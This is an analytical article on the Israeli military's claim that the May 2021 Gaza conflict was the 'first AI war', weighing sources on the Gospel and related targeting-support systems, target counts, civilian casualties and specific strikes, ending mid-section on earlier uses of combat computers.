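# The Israeli military's claim that the May 2021 Gaza conflict was the "first AI war"

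## What the Israeli military claimed in May 2021

On 27 May 2021, six days after a ceasefire ended a short war between Israel and Hamas in the Gaza Strip, the Jerusalem Post published *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war*. In it, the paper's military reporter, Anna Ahronheim, wrote that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) was calling the campaign, which it had named Operation Guardian of the Walls, "the first artificial-intelligence war". The phrase came back into use after October 2023, when a far larger war in Gaza drew attention to the Gospel, one of the programs Ahronheim had named, and to another system called Lavender. Who made the original claim, and in what words, is less clear than the headline suggests.

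The fighting ran from 10 to 21 May, which most accounts count as eleven days and some as twelve. It followed weeks of tension in Jerusalem and began with a rocket barrage from Hamas, the Islamist movement that took power in Gaza in 2007. *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), written by retired American officers for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), counts it as the fourth major round of hostilities since Israel withdrew from the territory in 2005. *Has Artificial Intelligence Triumphed over Terrorism?* (Antebi, 2022) reports that more than 4,360 rockets and mortar shells were fired towards Israel and that the IDF attacked more than 1,500 targets in Gaza. The IDF did not launch a ground invasion. Rockets killed 11 people in Israel, and anti-tank fire killed one soldier. Ahronheim reported that Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas runs, had counted at least 243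 Palestinian dead, including 66 children and teenagers.

### Targets, and the problem of running out of them

In military usage, a target is a person, building or object that an armed force has identified as something it may attack, even if it never does. A target bank is the list of targets that a military prepares before or during a conflict. In May 2021, Israel's targets included rocket launchers, weapons stores, drones, offices and the homes of commanders.

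In earlier Gaza wars, Israel kept running short of targets. The Jerusalem Post later explained that the IDF built up its target bank in peacetime, but the supply shrank once fighting began, either because the air force hit the best targets in the first days or because Hamas and its allies moved people and weapons out of the places Israel knew about. Fighters who came into the open to fire rockets revealed their positions, but finding a commander's new hiding place took a lot of new intelligence.

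The IDF's answer to this was the Targets Directorate. *Israel's Targeting AI*, Noah Sylvia's commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, dates its announcement to 2019. It describes hundreds of soldiers and analysts who use drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance and open sources to fill the target bank before a war begins. English-language accounts translate the directorate's name in several ways and differ slightly on its age. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, from the war that began in 2023, places it inside Military Intelligence and gives its age as four years. Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff during the 2021 campaign, gave it as three in a June 2023 interview quoted by The Jewish Press (2024). According to Lappin's *IDF Now Identifies as Many Targets in a Month*, Kochavi said the new centre connected the IDF's existing sensors and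 sources to "advanced artificial intelligence". The IDF therefore put hundreds of people to work on finding targets and gave them new software at about the same time, so any rise in output after 2019 combines the effects of both.

The software was largely machine learning, meaning programs that find patterns in past examples and use them to sort or score new cases. An analyst might give such a program aerial images of known launch sites and have it rank new images by how closely they resemble those sites. The IDF has presented the Gospel as a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), Blaise Misztal of JINSA stressed that an intelligence analyst reviews any potential target the system flags. Ahronheim's article did not claim that machines chose what to bomb, though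 the phrase "AI war" could suggest that to a casual reader.

### What the Jerusalem Post reported

Ahronheim's main source was an unnamed senior officer in the Intelligence Corps. Besides quoting the officer, she gave a fairly detailed account of how the IDF had used AI, most of it in her own voice or credited to "the military".

In the years before the fighting, Ahronheim wrote, the IDF had adapted technology from the civilian market and moved all its data on armed groups in Gaza onto one platform. Soldiers in Unit 8200, the signals-intelligence unit, then wrote the algorithms for three programs that built on this platform. The Gospel generated recommendations for the research division of Military Intelligence, whose staff used them to produce targets for the air force. The Alchemist warned troops in the field of possible attacks through a tablet that unit commanders carried. Ahronheim gave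 only the name of the third program, Depth of Wisdom. Two years later, *Embracing the Organized Mess* (Dolinko and Antebi, 2023), a study of Israeli defence AI, added only that the program was classified.

A separate unit, 9900, handled satellite imagery. Ahronheim wrote that its systems could automatically detect changes in the terrain, which let the military find launching positions and hit them after they had fired. Her example was 14 rocket launchers beside a school. She also credited "Big Data" with helping to map the tunnel network under Gaza that Israelis call the Metro. The officer, however, attributed the tunnel work to years of effort, unconventional thinking and combining the intelligence division's power with people in the field, without mentioning AI.

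Ahronheim gave only rough numbers in the article. She wrote that the IDF had gathered "thousands" of targets in Gaza over the previous two years, roughly since the Targets Directorate was founded, and "hundreds" more in real time during the fighting. On those figures, Israel had already identified most of its potential targets by 10 May. AI may well have helped to identify them, but Ahronheim did not say how many targets in either group came from software. Her July article, *The AI game changer*, repeated the sentence about hundreds of real-time targets and added that they came "thanks to" Unit 8200's programs, but offered no new evidence for this.

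Ahronheim wrote that "the military believes" AI helped to shorten the fighting by gathering targets quickly and effectively "using super-cognition", a term she did not explain. She did not quote any officer saying this. If anything, the officer she did quote suggested the opposite, saying that a new multidisciplinary centre was producing hundreds of targets as events unfolded, so that the military could "continue to fight as long as it needs to". Both statements can be true, since a military that finds targets faster might reach its aims sooner and might also be able to fight for months. But the officer credited the directorate with helping the IDF to keep fighting, which is what the IDF had set it up to do.

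### "World's first" and "first for the IDF"

The wording changes between the top of the article and the quotations further down. The headline on The Jerusalem Post's own page includes the phrase "the world's first AI war", while the line beneath it mentions only that the IDF used artificial intelligence and supercomputing. Ahronheim's opening sentence omits "world's" and reports, without quotation marks or a named speaker, that the military is calling the operation the first artificial-intelligence war. The officer, whose words The EurAsian Times reprinted at length, said that AI was, "for the first time", a "key component and power multiplier in fighting the enemy", and that this was "a first-of-its-kind campaign for the IDF".

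The officer claimed that the IDF had never before fought in this way, which is a much smaller claim than that nobody had. "For the first time" has no stated scope, and a reader who has just read the headline will take it as a claim about the whole history of war, but the officer's next sentence limits it to the IDF.

A second Israeli outlet supports the same narrow reading. In Ynetnews' *How data and AI drove the IDF operation in Gaza*, also from May 2021, a senior intelligence official calls the operation "an artificial intelligence war" in which the IDF had for the first time adopted what could be described as machine learning. The official does not call it the first such war, and "first" again refers only to the IDF's own history. Ahronheim's July article says the IDF had been working on AI for decades, so the novelty must lie in relying on it during a campaign. Most of the Ynetnews piece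 is about the "attack cells" in which IDF officers sat with operatives of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. In its main scene, a cell is about to bomb a Hamas commander's house when an officer reports people under a palm tree nearby. A Shin Bet man telephones the neighbour, an aircraft fires a warning missile at the road, the people scatter, and the bomb falls. People make every decision in the scene, and AI is not mentioned.

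Still, the Ynetnews report makes it unlikely that the Jerusalem Post invented the phrase. Someone in Israeli intelligence was probably using "AI war" with reporters that month, perhaps in a single briefing. Israel National News reported many of the same details, including the tunnel mapping and Unit 9900's imagery, but did not use the phrase, so it may have been one person's wording more than an agreed line.

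It is more doubtful that this was ever the IDF's official position. A handful of searches in Hebrew and English found no text published by the IDF that contains the phrase, though one may exist. JINSA's task force was well placed to find one, because its members travelled to Israel and spoke with senior officials, whose briefings its endnotes cite repeatedly. Yet for the sentence stating that Israel's military "has described" its operations as the first AI war, the endnote cites only Ahronheim's article of 27 May.

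Israel's defence ministry later made a similar boast. On 1 December 2025 it published *This is the First Robotics War* on its website. The piece appeared under the name of Yaron Sarig, who heads the ministry's AI and autonomy office, so anyone who wants to dispute the claim can direct questions to him.

### How the phrase spread

News reports dropped the qualifier "for the IDF" almost at once. The EurAsian Times' *Israel Says It Fought World's First "Artificial Intelligence War" Against Hamas* attributed the claim in the Post's headline to Israel. Its first sentence went further, saying that the IDF claimed the world's first use of AI and supercomputing in a war, apparently combining the Post's headline with the line beneath it. The same article also included the officer's narrower words. Faulkner's *Israel*, on the Christian site Worthy News, likewise said that Israel had described the operation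 as the world's first AI war, and credited the Jerusalem Post. By July, Ahronheim herself was writing that "the IDF called" it the first AI war.

Analysts took up the claim next. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan predicted that the operation would go down in military history as the first campaign to really test relations between humans and machines. JINSA's version followed in October 2021. In June 2022 Antebi, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies and a reserve major in its air force, wrote that the operation had "earned itself the nickname", without saying who gave it. She was more modest at a later conference, where she placed the IDF "among the first" to put AI into operational use, according to the headline of Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*. Sylvia was also careful in the RUSI commentary, writing that Israel claimed to have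 used AI and that the claim led to headlines about a first AI war.

None of these later accounts adds independent evidence that the IDF made the larger claim. Several trace back to one newspaper article, and the others name no better source. In 2026, Ynetnews' *The bots struck at dawn* applied the label to the war with Iran instead, in the caption "How the IDF's first AI war is being fought".

### Four claims in one phrase

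"The first AI war" bundles together several assertions that could be true or false independently, and different people made them.

1. *AI helped to produce targets.* The officer implied this, and Ahronheim spelled it out in her account of the Gospel. It also has the firmest backing from people speaking in public. Besides Kochavi there is Col. Yoav, commander of Unit 8200's AI centre, who told a conference that AI had identified commanders of Hamas missile units during the operation, as reported in Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*.

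2. *AI was a key component of the campaign.* This is the officer's own assertion, nearly word for word. It is harder to check than the first, because it depends on how the campaign would have gone with the same analysts, aircraft and two years of preparation but without the software.

3. *AI made the campaign shorter and more precise.* The officer's quoted words contain neither half. Ahronheim attributed the belief about length to "the military", and wrote in her own voice that data analysed through AI let the air force match its munitions to each target. JINSA later argued at more length that the technology had protected civilians, though its authors credited the short war to "Momentum", the IDF's doctrine of hitting hard and fast from the first day.

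4. *It was the first war of its kind.* The officer said so of the IDF alone. Ahronheim's opening sentence credited the military with a claim that had no such limit, the Post's headline added "world's", and the outlets that copied it kept the addition. Testing this part means looking at other armies' wars, and settling how much AI a war needs before it counts as an AI war, which neither the officer nor Ahronheim tried to do.

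## What official and sympathetic accounts say the systems did

Retired American officers whom JINSA sent to Israel in 2021 gave the fullest public description of how the IDF produced its targets that May, in about three pages of their October 2021 report. Israeli officers have since added details in interviews and at conferences. The American and Israeli officers largely agree on the order of the steps but much less on how many targets the process produced, and almost none of them mentions how many were wrong.

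### From sensor to strike

The JINSA officers write that the IDF first spent several years gathering billions of pieces of signals and other intelligence on Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The material covered how the two groups organised their forces, what they had built and their daily routines. It came from drones, F-35 aircraft, seismic monitors along the border and other systems. Gaza is 25 miles long and at most 8 miles wide, and Israel controls its airspace and coastal waters, which made it much easier for the IDF to watch the same places for years.

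Military Intelligence then set up a clearing house to bring all this together in a single database that algorithms could process. It also worked with the IDF's Cyber Defense Directorate to move data from older systems into a new cloud. Much of the work was bureaucratic. The IDF disbanded some intelligence units that were ineffective or uncooperative, and changed its classification procedures so that material could move more freely. Analysts had to change their habits too. Some of the improvement since the 2014 war probably came from the sharing itself, which would have helped analysts even without machine learning.

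With the data in one place, the IDF could train software on the patterns of known targets, such as command posts and rocket launchers. In JNS's *‘There is no target that cannot be cracked. Period.’*, an interview from the months after the fighting, a deputy commander of Unit 8200 identified only as Colonel Y described a hypothetical case in which someone in Gaza digs a pit for firing rockets and stretches a cloth over it. The unit runs a very heavy algorithm over everything visible, from satellite images to the view from military observation posts. The algorithm picks out the disturbed ground and the cloth, which the colonel said "looks no different from any clothesline in Gaza", and estimates how many days the digging took. The unit then combines this with intelligence from other sources and turns the result into coordinates. The other sources matter because plenty of people dig holes and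 hang up cloth for innocent reasons.

Those coordinates were a recommendation. Colonel Y. said that the Gospel, the program that generated them, did not remove the need to research and analyse targets. The JINSA officers describe "man-machine teams" in which analysts reviewed what the software had flagged. The results went into target folders, the military's files on each target, which the JINSA officers judged much more detailed, accurate and timely than in 2014. Lawyers at the IDF's Southern Command approved each target during planning, and air force lawyers sometimes checked the method of attack. The chief of staff personally approved the most valuable targets, such as tower blocks. A battlefield management system then sent the intelligence to combat units and matched targets with guided weapons. *America's Lesson from Gaza* says the units also received real-time information about a target's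 surroundings.

Once the fighting began, aircraft, drones and tanks collected new data on where rockets came from and how fighters moved in response to Israeli strikes. The JINSA officers write that this allowed the IDF to generate several hundred new targets within days, mainly in the second half of the conflict, when it had used up much of its pre-war list.

Some steps are better documented than others. The JINSA officers cite one briefing from their trip for the database and the reorganisation. Their paragraphs on machine learning and man-machine teams have no endnotes, though Colonel Y.'s interview supports their general account. The review is the least documented step. Neither the JINSA officers nor Colonel Y. described what an analyst saw on the screen in May 2021, how long the analyst spent on each recommendation or what it took to reject one.

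Outsiders have had to guess how much the software did. In the RUSI commentary, Sylvia thought it most likely that machines found patterns in the intelligence and people created the target. Colonel Y. credited the software with more, saying that during the operation "the system alone created hundreds of new targets in only four days". They may mean different things by "target". If a target is a set of coordinates, the software could have made hundreds by itself, but if it is a finished folder that a lawyer has approved, people must have done much of the work.

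### The human bottleneck

*The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book published in English under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", explains why the IDF wanted such a system. Davies and McKernan, in *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*, later named its author as Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200. According to AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024), which reproduces the opening of a magazine investigation, Sariel wanted a machine that could generate thousands of potential targets during a war. It would relieve a "human bottleneck" in locating new targets and deciding whether to approve them.

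Amos Harel of the newspaper Haaretz reviewed the book, and Grunberg's blog post *Synergy* reprints long extracts from his review. Sariel took as his model the IDF's response to a wave of stabbings in 2015, when analysts supplied examples of past attacks and computers searched databases for similar signs. He thought people were still needed because a machine cannot understand context and has no ethics. He called the combination of people and machines "super-cognition". Ahronheim used the same word without explaining it in her Jerusalem Post article, so whoever briefed her had probably read the book or worked with its author.

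The book argues for building a targeting machine and cannot show how well one worked. It is still useful because it identifies two bottlenecks, locating targets and approving them, and the accounts of May 2021 describe faster progress only on the first. For approval, they describe analysts, lawyers and commanders, and no software that made decisions. If a program finds candidates ten times faster but the same people have to approve them, a backlog forms at approval. The IDF would then need more reviewers or faster reviews. The hundreds of staff in the Targets Directorate may have met part of that need, but no one has published figures on their workload.

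### Counting the targets

Aviv Kochavi gave the most quoted figures in Ynet's June 2023 interview, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He said that "once this machine was activated" during the operation, it generated 100 new targets every day, and the IDF attacked half of them. In the past, he said, the IDF had produced 50 targets in Gaza in a year. People who quote him on the power of AI often miss that by "machine" he meant the whole directorate, including its staff as well as its software.

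Colonel Yoav, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, gave a lower number at Tel Aviv University in 2023. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* reports him saying that new digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets" in ten days, which had at times taken almost a year. Israel Defense reports that he described a bank of 200 new targets made with the unit's AI tools, and Ynet that he spoke of 200 targets "for elimination". Yoav also said that people had referred to the conflict as "the first digital war", a slightly different phrase from the one in Ahronheim's headline.

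Much of his talk was about a tool for finding people. Its users enter a list of people whom intelligence has already incriminated. The program works out their close contacts, calculates which features matter, ranks other people by those features and puts forward the names of those above a threshold. Israel Defense presents this tool as an addition to the Gospel and the Alchemist.

Even so, many readers know the 200 as the Gospel's output. In the OPB article, Geoff Brumfiel of the American broadcaster NPR wrote that about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in 2021 came from the Gospel. His source for the 200 was unnamed "press reports". *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), from the Lieber Institute, the law of war centre at West Point, attributes them to the people-finding tool instead. Yoav's remarks, as the three outlets reported them, don't establish which tool produced the 200. He was counting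 targets that the IDF produced, which it may or may not have struck. Brumfiel also quoted a general estimate by Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government.

| Source | Targets | Period | Comparison offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| JINSA | Over 1,500 struck, old and new | 11 days | As many as in 50 days in 2014 |
| JINSA | Several hundred new | "A matter of days" | Could have taken a year |
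| Colonel Y. (JNS) | Hundreds new, from the Gospel | 4 days | None |
| Kochavi (Ynet) | 100 new a day, half attacked | Not stated | 50 a year in Gaza |
| Colonel Yoav (The Jerusalem Post) | 200 new | 10 days | Almost a year |
| Mimran (OPB) | About 200 suggested by the Gospel and related systems | 10–12 days | 50–100 in 300 days, by 20 officers |

If the directorate had kept up Kochavi's rate for all 11 days, it would have produced 1,100 new targets, and the IDF would have attacked about 550 of them. That is more than "several hundred" and far more than 200. But Kochavi did not say when the machine was activated. Over four days, the period Colonel Y. mentioned, his rate would give 400 new targets, 200 of them attacked. That fits the JINSA officers' "several hundred" and matches the figure of 200.

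This is only one possible way to reconcile the figures. Nobody has said that the directorate ran at full speed for exactly four days, and the figures match only if Yoav's 200 were targets attacked, which the three outlets did not report. It is just as possible that Yoav was counting the output of Unit 8200's tools, at 20 a day, while Kochavi was counting everything the directorate produced.

On either reading, the IDF had presumably identified most of the targets it hit before the fighting, since subtracting 200 or 550 from 1,500 leaves between 950 and 1,300. The JINSA officers give machine learning some of the credit for those too, but no number. The Gospel can hardly have found many of them if, as Colonel Y. said, the IDF first tested it during the operation and had used it for only a few months by the time of the interview. Other programs or people must have found the rest. The size of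 the pre-war list is also uncertain. Ahronheim wrote of "thousands" of targets, yet the IDF had struck only about 820 by 16 May, around when the JINSA officers say the list was running low. Many of the thousands may have been unusable by then.

The comparisons with the past are even less reliable. Kochavi put the number of targets found in a year before AI at 50, Yoav at 200 and the JINSA officers at several hundred. A rate of 100 a day is 730 times Kochavi's old rate. Yet JNS's *IDF identifies as many targets in a month*, from when he was still chief of staff, reports him saying that the IDF now identified a year's worth of targets in a month or two, a six- to twelvefold increase. The Jerusalem Post gives a similar figure for the target-bank unit's regular work, from 10 targets in ten days before 2019 to about 100. These smaller multiples are the better guide, though even the tenfold increase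 was not due to AI alone. The larger ones compare days of fighting with quiet years, and fighting exposes more targets whatever software the analysts have.

Antebi's 2022 article gives another reason to be cautious about how much AI contributed. In its title she asks whether artificial intelligence has triumphed over terrorism, and she describes an operation that combined air defence, long-range weapons and many intelligence systems. She lists AI alongside drones and the digital equipment of ground forces, and aims to judge their effect from both successes and failures. Colonel Y. described one failure. The government badly wanted to find and kill Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military commander, and Yahya Sinwar, its leader in Gaza, but Unit 8200 worked hard on it and "could not make a breakthrough".

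### The rejected targets

The JINSA officers report that when analysts examined a possible target and decided it was not one, the IDF did not keep the record. It therefore had plenty of examples of targets to train its software on, but lacked examples of what was not a target. Brumfiel, drawing on their report, wrote that this had biased the system's training. Misztal, who worked on the report, told him in 2023 that he hoped the IDF had since fixed the problem.

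The lost records of cases that analysts had rejected would have been unusually valuable for training. A program can learn something from ordinary buildings picked at random, but most of those look nothing like a weapons store, so they are easy to tell apart from one. The rejected cases were harder because they had looked suspicious enough for someone to check. In Colonel Y.'s example, they would be the holes under cloths that turned out to be wells or building work.

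A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an area has 10,000 buildings, 200 of which have a military use. The software correctly flags 180 of those 200 (90%) and wrongly flags 196 of the other 9,800 (2%). Analysts then receive 376 flags, and 52% of them are wrong despite the 2% error rate, because harmless buildings outnumber military ones by 49 to 1. The result depends heavily on that error rate. At 1%, about a third of the flags would be wrong, and at 4%, more than two thirds would be.

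These numbers are made up, and the IDF's real error rate could be much better or worse. The IDF itself would have had trouble measuring it. To check the 90%, it could set aside some known targets and count how many the software found. To check the 2%, it would need a good sample of buildings it knew to be harmless, including some that looked suspicious. Buildings that analysts had already examined and rejected as targets would have been useful but not enough by themselves, because they are harder to classify than the average building.

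Human review can correct many of these errors. If analysts in the example catch nine out of ten false positives and keep every real target, about 20 mistakes remain among 200 approved targets. If they catch only half, 98 remain among 278, or 35%. How many they catch depends on whether they have time and information that the software lacked. An analyst who looks at the same image of the same cloth may make the same mistake. Mimran told Brumfiel that under pressure analysts become more likely to accept a recommendation, right or wrong. Lawyers can judge whether the army may bomb a rocket workshop, but they rely on the intelligence to determine whether the building is one. Reviewers also cannot restore the 20 military buildings that the software missed, because they see only the buildings it flagged.

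Reviewers' decisions can also improve the software if someone records them. The JINSA officers describe a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms got better as more data came in, but that depends on the data including the mistakes. Yoav said in 2023 that his unit used intelligence officers' feedback to improve its people-finding algorithm, but he did not say whether it had done so in May 2021. He also said that wartime brought "a lot of edge cases", meaning unusual situations that software handles badly, and that his unit updated its systems 150 times in ten days. That is an average of 15 changes a day to systems in use during a war, which leaves little time to test each one.

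### Who supplied the evidence

Nearly everyone who vouches for these systems worked on them, commanded people who did or learned about them from the IDF. The JINSA officers spent dozens of hours talking with the IDF and made several of their charts from its data. Their count of 1,500 targets comes from Israel's foreign ministry. They asked to interview Palestinian security officials but could not, which they blamed on the pandemic. Wald and Ashley belonged to the same task force, so Wald and colleagues are repeating its findings when they write that AI and better data-sharing helped to generate hundreds of new targets. Antebi lectures at the air force's academy. Kochavi wanted to prove a doubter wrong. He told Ynet that a senior general had once insisted that AI "doesn't win wars", and that he had teased the general about it after the operation.

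These accounts may still be accurate. They draw on access that critics lacked, and their admissions are easier to believe than their boasts, since neither the JINSA officers nor Colonel Y. had anything to gain by mentioning lost records or a failed manhunt. But none of the accounts cites an independent audit. An auditor would want to know how many possible targets the software flagged in May 2021, how many of them analysts rejected, how many the IDF struck, and how many of the targets struck matched their descriptions in the target folders. Kochavi's remark that the IDF attacked half of its new targets is the closest anyone has come to giving a rejection rate, and he did not explain what happened to the other half. Analysts may have rejected them, or the ceasefire may have come before the IDF could strike them.

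## What the fighting and other wars show

If AI made the Israeli campaign more precise, that should appear in the record of who died. The UN, Israel and Palestinian rights groups each counted the dead of May 2021 and reached similar totals, but they disagree about how many were fighters.

### Who died

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) later counted 261 Palestinians killed in Gaza, at least 130 of them civilians, in *Implementation of Human Rights Council resolutions S-9/1 and S-12/1* (2022). Israeli attacks killed at least 241, and Palestinian rockets that fell short may have killed at least 18. The office could not say who killed the other two.

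The figure of 130 is a minimum, because the UN could not classify everyone. Common Dreams (2021), an American news site, reported an earlier UN breakdown of 260 deaths, including 64 members of armed groups and at least 129 civilians. The other 67 people were unclassified, so the civilian share could be anywhere from about 50% to 75%. The UN defined a civilian as someone who did not belong to armed forces and was not taking a direct part in hostilities when they died. Its humanitarian office, OCHA, said in *Gaza Strip* (2021) that the data came from at least three independent and reliable sources, and that a victim's civilian status does not determine whether the killing was lawful.

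JINSA published Israeli estimates that 264 people had died, including 120 civilians, and that Hamas rockets had killed 20 of those civilians. Israel's early claims implied a much higher share of militants. Israel National News reported that the IDF had killed around 200 militants and 25 commanders, when Gaza's health officials put the total death toll at 232. Al Mezan, a Palestinian rights group, counted the deaths with two partners and found a higher share of civilians than the estimates JINSA published.

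| Count | Total dead | Fighters | Civilians | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, mid-2021 (Common Dreams) | 260 | 64 | At least 129 | 50–75% |
| UN, 2022 (OHCHR) | 261 | Not given | At least 130 | About 50% or more |
| Israeli estimate (JINSA) | 264 | 99 confirmed, 40 probable | 120 | 45% |
| Palestinian groups (Al Mezan) | 240, by Israeli forces only | Not given | 151 | 63% |

The case of Mohammed Nusseir, a 23-year-old barley trader, shows how such differences arise. He died on 10 May when a missile hit a family packing grain near Beit Hanoun. The IDF put his picture on a poster of "activists" it had killed. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2021), his brother and three others said he belonged to no armed group, and no group claimed him on its website, as armed groups usually do when a fighter dies. Israeli officials had also blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket for the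 explosion, which is hard to reconcile with the IDF's claim to have killed him.

### The comparison with 2014

The best statistical case for greater precision comes from a comparison with the 2014 war. A UN commission of inquiry put the Palestinian death toll that year at 2,251, including 1,462 civilians. JINSA says Israel hit about 1,500 targets in each war. On those figures, Palestinian deaths per target fell ninefold, from about three for every two targets in 2014 to about one for every six in 2021.

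The size of the drop depends on the target count for 2014. The UN commission reported more than 6,000 Israeli airstrikes that year. Strikes and targets are different units, but if the number of targets was closer to 6,000, the drop would be only about twofold.

Even a ninefold drop would be weak evidence of AI's effect, because so much else had changed. In 2014 Israel sent ground troops into Gaza and fired tens of thousands of tank and artillery shells. In 2021 its troops stayed out, and OHCHR counted 2,455 shells. The air force also used thousands of guided bombs, including small ones that could hit a single floor of a building. Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, stopped about 1,600 of the 1,750 projectiles heading for populated areas, which gave commanders time to warn residents and less reason to invade. JINSA credits AI with part of Iron Dome's improvement, so AI may have indirectly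 saved lives in Gaza, but through air defence rather than the Gospel.

Warnings also helped keep the death toll low in 2021. JINSA reports that Israel struck 20 high-rise towers without killing a civilian, and it credits the IDF's care in warning the occupants and designing the strikes. But the IDF had warned residents in 2014 as well, so it is less clear that warnings explain the difference in death tolls between the two wars.

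The civilian share of deaths is a better test of whether Israel had improved at telling fighters from civilians, since it depends less on how much each side fired. The UN commission put that share at 65% in 2014, which is within the UN's range of 50% to 75% for 2021. The UN data are therefore consistent with either a large improvement or none.

### The tunnel strikes of 14 May

The largest operation of the campaign was an attack on Hamas's tunnels under northern Gaza. Shortly after midnight on 14 May, 160 aircraft dropped 450 munitions on them in 22 minutes, according to JINSA. Eyal Weizman, an architect and longtime critic of Aviv Kochavi, described the plan in *Tunnel Vision*, published in the London Review of Books. The IDF moved troops to the border and let foreign reporters believe that a ground invasion had begun, so that Hamas fighters would run to their positions underground. The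 army expected to bury 600 to 1,000 of them.

The next day a senior officer said it was unclear whether the strikes had killed any fighters, but that "potentially they are hundreds" (The Nomad Today). Al-Monitor (2021) soon reported that only a few dozen had gone into the tunnels. Lev Ram later wrote in *Why did the IDF attack on Hamas's 'Metro' not go as planned?* that the demolition "did not work to the expected extent". *Maariv*, Jerusalem24's summary of an Israeli newspaper's investigation, says the IDF placed 20 tanks on the border for the ruse and Hamas did not fall for it. JINSA also says Hamas saw through the deception, because the force was too small for a credible invasion. According to Weizman, the army admitted in August that the plan had failed, having inflicted only a handful of casualties on Hamas that night.

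The overall death toll supports the later accounts. If at least 130 of the UN's 261 dead were civilians, at most 131 were fighters, and they died across Gaza over 11 days. Israel's own estimate was 139 fighters. Some bodies were recovered late. OCHA's *Escalation in the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and Israel* records nine, apparently fighters, that reached a hospital on 21 May, about ten days after strikes on a different tunnel. But the UN's total rose only from 242 at the ceasefire to 261 in the later reports, an increase too small to include hundreds of men buried on 14 May.

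The IDF says AI played a part in this operation. Israel National News reported that Unit 9900 used it to identify areas relevant to the tunnels and followed the digging for years through drones, photographs and sensors. Al-Monitor describes the same years of mapping as painstaking intelligence work and does not mention AI. Even if the software was very good at finding tunnels, the plan also depended on Hamas believing that an invasion was coming and sending fighters into the tunnels, and that part failed.

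It is also uncertain how much of the tunnel network the bombs destroyed. The IDF believed it had destroyed 60 miles of tunnel during the campaign, out of about 220. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, cites captured documents in which Hamas's leaders afterwards approved $225,000 for more blast doors, so they evidently thought they still had tunnels worth protecting.

### Al-Wahda Street

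Two nights later, at about 1 a.m. on 16 May, the air force attacked al-Wahda Street and nearby roads in central Gaza City for four minutes. Three residential buildings collapsed. Human Rights Watch counted 44 civilians killed, 18 of them children. OHCHR puts the number at 45 and JINSA at 42. OHCHR also says the IDF issued no warning.

The IDF said it had been aiming at tunnels, and later said the target was an underground command centre. Human Rights Watch, whose researchers in Gaza interviewed witnesses and inspected strike sites, found that the missiles had hit the road or pavement beside the buildings. It concluded that the attack was unlawful because Israel had produced no evidence that there was a military target there, or that any such target was important enough to justify the risk. Israel had refused entry to the organisation's senior researchers and held any intelligence that could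 confirm its explanation. JINSA accepts that the target was a tunnel network and says its collapse brought down the buildings above.

Neither Human Rights Watch's summary of the strike nor the accounts by OHCHR and JINSA link it to AI. If the IDF's explanation is right, the target belonged to the network that Unit 9900 had mapped partly with AI, so a connection is possible, though this is an inference. The disaster may also have had nothing to do with identifying the target, since a military can locate a tunnel correctly and still misjudge how a bomb exploding beneath the street will affect an apartment block.

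The al-Wahda Street attack killed about a third of the civilians the UN confirmed dead. Human Rights Watch investigated two other strikes in detail, one near Beit Hanoun and one that destroyed a house in al-Shati refugee camp. Together, the three attacks killed 62 civilians, nearly half the UN's minimum count, though Israel disputes responsibility for the one near Beit Hanoun. An average over 1,500 targets therefore hides how much of the civilian toll came from a few attacks. Most strikes may well have been as careful as JINSA says, while a few bad decisions caused much of the harm.

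On 15 May the IDF destroyed al-Jalaa tower, which housed the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, after telling everyone inside to leave. Nobody was killed. The IDF later said Hamas had been developing equipment there to jam Iron Dome. OHCHR's *Human rights situation in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem* (2022) cites media reports of significant gaps in the intelligence-gathering behind the attack. If those reports are right, the intelligence on at least one of the campaign's best-known targets was weaker than JINSA's praise for the IDF's target folders would suggest.

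### Rocket fire and the length of the war

The Jerusalem Post reported that the military believed AI had shortened the fighting, but a finding in JINSA's generally admiring report casts doubt on this. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad fired 711 rockets on 11 May. The daily number fell to about 300 on 17 May, but held steady in the later part of the war and reached 420 on 20 May, the last full day. JINSA thought Hamas was probably saving its stock in case the war lasted as long as the one in 2014, and did not think Israel had significantly depleted the rockets or launchers.

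The size of the arsenal supports this. JINSA estimates that the two groups started with about 13,000 rockets and fired 3,525, a little over a quarter. At that pace, the rest would have lasted roughly another month, before subtracting whatever Israel had destroyed. Middle East Forum's *Understanding Israel's Destruction of Hamas' "Metro"* reports the IDF's view that Hamas became less effective against cities such as Tel Aviv after the tunnel strikes. That may be so, but rationing rockets could produce the same pattern.

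So the war did not end because software had helped Israel disarm Hamas. AI might still have shortened it by letting Israel reach its other goals sooner and accept a ceasefire. JINSA argues that fast, intense strikes had this effect, and suggests that Israel may have chosen to target tunnels and weapons workshops instead of launchers. But Egypt, Qatar and the UN brokered the truce under growing international pressure, and the timing of a truce depends on much besides the supply of targets. The Gaza war of November 2012, fought years before the Gospel existed, lasted eight days, three fewer than the 2021 war.

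### Which "first"?

Whether the May 2021 conflict was the first "AI war" depends on what the phrase means. At its loosest, it could cover any war in which a computer advised people about what to shoot, which would date the first AI war to the 1980s or earlier. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that in 1988 the combat system aboard the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

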